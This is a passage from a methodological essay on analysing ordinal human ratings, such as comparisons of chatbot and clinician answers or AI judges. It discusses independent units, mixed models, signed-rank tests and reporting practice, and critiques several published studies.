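We can compare the losses from treating rating steps as equal and from ignoring raters by expressing both as a proportion of the sample. The scoring figures are the calculated losses for independent ratings, and the rater figures come from Steen and Markert's false-positive rates.

| Problem | Case | Share of the sample lost |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-step scores | three categories, fairly even ratings | less than 1% |
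| Equal-step scores | six categories, most ratings near the top | about 17% |
| Ignoring raters | 60 raters, 5 documents each | about 20% |
| Ignoring raters | 3 raters, 100 documents each | about 82% |

Equal-step scores reduce the test's power, but its p-value is still accurate. A test that ignores raters calculates its p-value as if none of the sample had been lost, so it produces too many false positives.

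Scoring can cause a much larger error if the analyst wants to compare readers' impressions of two systems and those impressions vary more for one system than the other, as in the false alarm based on Liddell and Kruschke's argument. With 100 independent ratings each of the old system and version 1 of the new one, a t-test would give a significant result about 69% of the time and a rank-sum test about half the time. Both rates would rise with larger samples.

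An analyst comparing the ratings themselves would not call those results false positives. But ignoring raters makes the p-value wrong whether the analyst is comparing ratings or impressions.

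## Choosing and reporting an analysis

Averaging has long been the usual choice. In 2019, Jacopo Amidei and colleagues reviewed papers on language generation and found that most treated ratings as interval data. Syiem and Velloso found more variety in human–computer interaction. The 94 papers they reviewed, all from a 2024 conference, contained 527 identifiable significance tests on ordinal data, of which 319 depended on the distances between categories.

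About half of the 319 were t-tests, analyses of variance and similar methods. The other 154 were rank methods, which many researchers choose because they want to avoid assuming distances between ratings. Of these, 61 were signed-rank tests and 93 were uses of the aligned rank transform, which subtracts averages from the ratings before ranking them.

Some researchers compared three or more conditions with the Friedman test, which uses only the order of the ratings, and then compared pairs of conditions with signed-rank tests, which also assume that the distances between ratings are meaningful. Sign tests would have avoided this extra assumption. In another 39 cases, the paper did not name the follow-up test.

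These figures describe what the tests assume and don't measure how many conclusions are wrong. Probably few are wrong when the comparison is simple and the difference is large. The survey also did not count analyses that ignored repeated raters or items, and ignoring these can distort results more than treating unequal steps on the rating scale as equal.

### AI and clinician answers about diabetes

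*Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these choices in a careful comparison of a chatbot with diabetes specialists. Each of the 12 cases paired an invented patient with a real glucose sensor record. Six senior UK clinicians each took two cases and answered 12 questions per case, as if writing to the patient. The chatbot, which used GPT-5.1 and extracts from medical guidelines, answered the same 144 questions.

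The same six clinicians then rated the answers without knowing who had written them, and never rated their own. Three clinicians rated each answer, which gave 864 ratings. Each rating covered six qualities on a scale from 1 to 5, and the overall score was their average. A score that combines several items is a Likert scale in the strict sense, so the case for averaging is stronger here than for a single helpfulness question.

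| Quality | Chatbot | Clinicians | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 4.37 | 3.58 | 0.78 (0.69 to 0.87) |
| Empathy | 4.37 | 3.30 | 1.06 (0.95 to 1.18) |
| Clinical accuracy | 4.40 | 3.84 | 0.56 (0.46 to 0.66) |
| Guideline adherence | 4.31 | 3.82 | 0.50 (0.39 to 0.60) |

The differences come from linear mixed models with random intercepts for cases and raters. In lme4's notation, the model is

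```
score ~ source + (1 | case) + (1 | rater)
```

The model has no random slopes, so the interval of 0.69 to 0.87 assumes that the chatbot's lead is the same for every clinician and in every case. With only six raters, the interval would widen to about 0.5 to 1.1 if the lead varied between clinicians with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

The chatbot's lead would almost certainly remain significant after the correction. With six raters, a difference must be about 2.6 standard errors to be significant, so the standard error would have to rise from 0.046 to 0.30 for the lead to lose significance. If variation between raters were the only cause, their preferences would need a standard deviation of about 0.74 points, and roughly one clinician in seven would then prefer the human answers. Reporting the average difference for each of the six raters would show whether preferences varied anywhere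 near that much.

The model also has no intercept for each answer, although three ratings of the same answer may resemble one another. The omission hardly matters here because the raters largely agreed that the chatbot's answers were better as a group, but hardly agreed on which answers were best within each group. The reliability of a single overall rating was 0.27 across all the answers, but only 0.15 among the chatbot's answers and 0.05 among the clinicians'.

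The human answers came from six writers, so a claim about clinicians in general must also allow for differences between writers. The chatbot scored higher than all six. If each writer had an even chance of beating the chatbot, the probability of all six results going the same way would be 2/64, or 0.031. This p-value is much larger than the published p < 0.001, but it is a fairer measure of the evidence about other clinicians.

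As a check, Guo and colleagues averaged the three ratings of each answer and ran a signed-rank test on the 144 pairs, because the differences were not normally distributed. The test gave p < 0.001. But lack of normality does little harm with 144 pairs. The main weakness was that the pairs were not independent, since each clinician had rated half of the answers on average, and the signed-rank test did not address this.

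The effect size for this test also looks wrong. The paper gives a rank-biserial correlation of about 0.95 and a rank sum of 479. All 144 ranks add up to 10,440, so if 479 is the smaller rank sum, the correlation is (9,961 − 479)/10,440 = 0.91, or less if some differences were zero. Dividing 9,961 by 10,440 gives 0.95, so the researchers may have forgotten to subtract the smaller sum. Readers can check this because the paper reports the rank sum.

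The study has other limits whichever test is used. The raters identified the source correctly in 81% of ratings, so the blinding largely failed. The chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the clinicians' 73, although the instructions had suggested 150 to 250. Adjusting for word count did not eliminate the lead, but length is hard to separate from authorship when the lengths differ this much.

For safety, Guo and colleagues published the count in each category. The raters had no concerns in 389 ratings of chatbot answers, minor concerns in 40 and major concerns in 3. For the clinicians' answers, the counts were 387, 42 and 3. Readers can see that these are nearly the same without having to accept a score for each category. Similar counts can still hide different problems, though. Of the 23 written comments about safety, 20 were about the chatbot, often because its advice did not match British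 prescribing rules.

### Small samples and weak checks

A signed-rank test can be significant with little evidence. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *StatABench*, wanted to show that their AI judge could tell a stronger language model from a weaker one. The judge scored both models' reports on three statistical tasks for seven qualities, such as structure and use of data. A signed-rank test on the seven pairs of average scores gave p = 0.016. The stronger model scored higher on all seven qualities, which gives the smallest two-sided p-value possible with seven pairs, 2/2⁷.

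However, the seven averages all come from the same three tasks, so one unusually good report could raise all seven. If the tasks are the independent pairs, there are only three pairs, and p cannot be lower than 2/2³ = 0.25.

Readers need to be able to check how an analysis handled ties. *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff, 2026) compared human and AI scores for answers to statistics questions, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the scores to avoid ties. Noise this small cannot change the order of different scores, but it breaks ties at random, so repeating the analysis with new noise can change the p-value. Giving tied values their average rank, with a stated rule for zero differences, would avoid this.

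Nagarkar and colleagues also treated a large p-value as a sign that an AI judge agreed with people. On the overall score, the DeepSeek model had the highest p-value of the three AI judges (0.75) but the lowest rank correlation with the human scores (0.30). The signed-rank test detects whether one judge tends to score higher than another, so a judge who makes large errors in both directions can still get a high p-value.

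It is useful to plan what to do if a mixed-effects model fails. In *Learning Latent Volumetric Dynamics for Multimodal Goal-Conditioned Robot Manipulation of Hair* (Zhao, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), 58 people rated simulated hairstyling by several robot systems. The researchers started with random intercepts for participants, tasks and individual demonstrations. If that fit was singular, they dropped the task intercepts. If the new fit was also singular, they restored the task intercepts and dropped those for demonstrations. As a last resort, they kept only the participant intercepts. They published this order and the final model for each outcome, so readers can see that the p-values did not decide the choice.

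Zhao and colleagues' signed-rank check was less informative. Participants saw a random selection of demonstrations, so only 9 to 18 people had rated both systems in any one comparison. One difference had p = 0.048 in the mixed model, which used 116 ratings, and p = 1.000 in the signed-rank test, which used nine people. They reasonably attribute the disagreement to the small number of pairs. But if the test's results can be dismissed for that reason when they disagree with the mixed model, they add little support when they agree with it.

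### From the question to the independent unit

The first step in choosing an analysis is to name the quantity the study should estimate, preferably before anyone sees the ratings. The question "Which system is better?" can mean several things, and the answer may depend on which one is meant.

| Question | Quantity | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|
| Which system earns more points under our scoring policy? | difference in average score | linear |
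| Which system more often gives readers a fully helpful answer? | difference in the share of "helpful" ratings | logistic |
| Which output do readers choose? | share of choices | logistic |
| Which system makes a better impression? | shift on the latent scale | ordinal |

The next step is to record how many raters and items there were, how many items each person rated, how many people rated each item, and whether the same person rated both systems on the same item. If people wrote some of the outputs, the number of writers matters too. These counts often show that a study with hundreds of ratings has only a handful of raters.

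The independent units are whatever a repeat of the study would need to sample anew to test the same claim. If the claim is about readers in general, the repeat would need new readers, so raters are a unit. If it is about posts in general, posts are a unit as well. A company that cares only about a fixed list of prompts can treat the prompts as fixed. Extra questions on the form and repeated scores from the same AI judge do not add units.

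### Averages or a mixed model

When only one kind of unit matters, or when each rater has separate items, the analyst can average the differences for each unit and use a simple test. Suppose eight readers each rate an old and a new system on 12 posts that no one else sees. Each reader's total is the number of steps by which the new system's ratings are higher, minus the number by which they are lower. The totals are 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 1 and −2.

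The average total is 4 steps over 12 posts, which is a lead of 4 × 0.5/12 = 0.17 per post with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. The only negative total has rank 2, so the rank sums are 34 and 2. A rank sum of 2 or less can arise in three ways: no negative totals, only the smallest one negative, or only the second smallest. Including the three equivalent patterns in the other direction gives 6 of 256 possible sign patterns, or p = 0.023. A paired t-test on the same eight totals gives p = 0.011.

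Either test is enough here, even though it reduces 96 pairs of ratings to eight reader averages. Each average reflects the reader's own leaning and the particular posts that reader saw. No two readers saw the same posts, so differences between posts show up as differences between readers, and the test accounts for variation from both.

Averaging also makes the signed-rank test less sensitive to the middle score. Averages over 12 posts take many more values than single differences, so their ranks usually change gradually as that score changes. The ranks still depend on the score mapping. The test cannot give p < 0.05 with fewer than six raters.

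The simple test is not enough if all eight readers rate the same 12 posts and the claim is about posts in general. A post that suits the new system then raises every reader's average, and comparing readers with one another cannot reveal this. With the standard deviations invented earlier for the Supernotes study, the test would estimate a standard error of about 0.070, when the true one is 0.101. If each reader rated a separate set of 12 posts, the same number of ratings would give a true standard error of 0.075, and the test would estimate it correctly.

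When raters share items and both count as samples, the analyst needs a mixed model with slopes for both. In a paired design, a convenient version uses one row per pair, with the difference between the two scores as the outcome:

```
difference ~ 1 + (1 | rater) + (1 | item)
```

The fixed intercept is the average difference between the systems. As in the logistic model of choices, the random intercepts capture how this difference varies between groups, which random slopes would capture in a model of the individual ratings.

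With only three or four experts, the realistic option is to treat them as fixed, average their ratings for each item, and draw conclusions only about these experts' judgement.

### Linear or ordinal, and one serious check

The choice between a linear and an ordinal model comes after these decisions. A linear model suits questions about a difference in average points under a scoring policy, or about a sum of several items. An ordinal model suits questions about the impressions behind the ratings, and predictions of the share of each answer. Fitting both is worthwhile if nearly everyone chooses the top category, or if the question is whether one lead is larger than another. If the models disagree, the analyst should look at the counts in each category before deciding which result to believe.

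Software can automate this step without resolving the earlier ones. In *CAFE*, the user declares whether the ratings are ordinal, binary or numeric, and the program fits the corresponding ordinal, logistic or linear mixed model. All three models have a random intercept for each input but no random slopes, so a model that suits the scale can still give an incorrect standard error.

The last step is a check that could overturn the result. Switching from a t-test to a signed-rank test on the same pairs is seldom a serious one, because both usually share the same dependence between ratings and the same equal steps. A better check targets the assumption most likely to be wrong:

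- If the categories may be unevenly spaced, repeat the analysis with middle scores of 0.2 and 0.8.
- If there are few raters, leave out one rater at a time and see whether the conclusion depends on a single person.
- If the mixed model has a suspiciously small standard error, test the rater averages on their own.
- If the whole procedure is in doubt, include a comparison with no real difference. CAFE's case study had a switch that left every answer unchanged, and the analysis correctly found no significant effect (p = 0.68).

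A single null comparison is a weak test of an analysis method, because a method with a false-positive rate of 40% would still pass it 60% of the time. Running the method on many random reshufflings of the labels is more informative, provided they keep each rater's ratings together.

### The procedure applied to the Supernotes

The natural quantity for the Supernotes study is the difference in average score under the Community Notes rule, since the notes were for that platform. The claim is about other readers and future posts, so the 42 people and the 100 posts are both units, and they overlap because about five people rated each post. This calls for the model of differences with random intercepts for raters and posts, fitted to the 504 pairs.

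That model would add to the published analysis an estimate of how much the Supernotes' lead varied between people and between posts, and an interval for the lead of 0.17 that allows for both. A signed-rank test on 42 averages, one per person, would be a simple test to report alongside it. This test would largely settle whether other readers would favour the Supernotes on similar posts, but it would not fully allow for several people having rated the same posts.

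To check the spacing, readers need to see how often each pair of answers occurred. De and colleagues did not publish those counts, so the ones in the table below are invented. Their totals match the shares of each answer estimated earlier from the published averages and intervals.

| Existing note | Supernote "not helpful" | Supernote "somewhat helpful" | Supernote "helpful" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
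| "not helpful" | 45 | 35 | 86 | 166 |
| "somewhat helpful" | 11 | 22 | 53 | 86 |
| "helpful" | 25 | 29 | 198 | 252 |
| Total | 81 | 86 | 337 | 504 |

The nine counts in the middle give most of the information a critic would want. The Supernote has 85 more "helpful" ratings and 85 fewer "not helpful" ratings, so its mean score is 85/504 = 0.17 higher whatever score between 0 and 1 is given to the middle rating. For each pair of differing ratings, it is also rated higher more often than lower (53 to 29, 35 to 11 and 86 to 25), so no ordered scoring could make the signed-rank test favour the existing notes.

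The diagonal shows 265 ties, more than half of all pairs. Among the other 239, the rank-biserial correlation is 0.50.

If the real counts looked like these, changing the spacing between the scores could not overturn the result. Variation between people and posts would be a harder test, but it can't be estimated from the table. The calculations with invented standard deviations suggest that the lead would remain after accounting for this variation, and De and colleagues could find out by fitting one more model to data they already have.

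### What to report

A reader should be able to judge the result, and ideally recalculate it, from a few items:

- **Counts per category for each system.** In a paired design, give the full table of pairs. Percentages are fine if the total is there too.
- **Numbers of raters and items.** Include how many items each person rated, how many people rated each item, and whether raters saw both systems.
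- **The score mapping.** Give the number for each category and say whether it is a policy or an assumption about how people use the scale.
- **The full model formula.** "A mixed-effects model" could mean one with or without slopes. Name the software, and say which terms were dropped after a singular fit and in what order.
- **The treatment of zeros and ties.** For a signed-rank test, give the number of zero differences, the two rank sums, and whether the p-value is exact or approximate.
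- **An effect size with an interval.** Use points or percentages where possible.

Confidence intervals are easy to leave out. *ScholarEval* (Moussa, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) had 18 experts judge two AI systems' feedback on research ideas, and its main table gives standardised coefficients with stars for significance, but no intervals. The coefficient for engagement with the literature is 0.61, with one star for p < 0.05. That is consistent with an interval from just above zero to 1.2, or with one from about 0.25 to 0.97. Adding the interval's two endpoints to the table would have shown readers how precise the estimate was.
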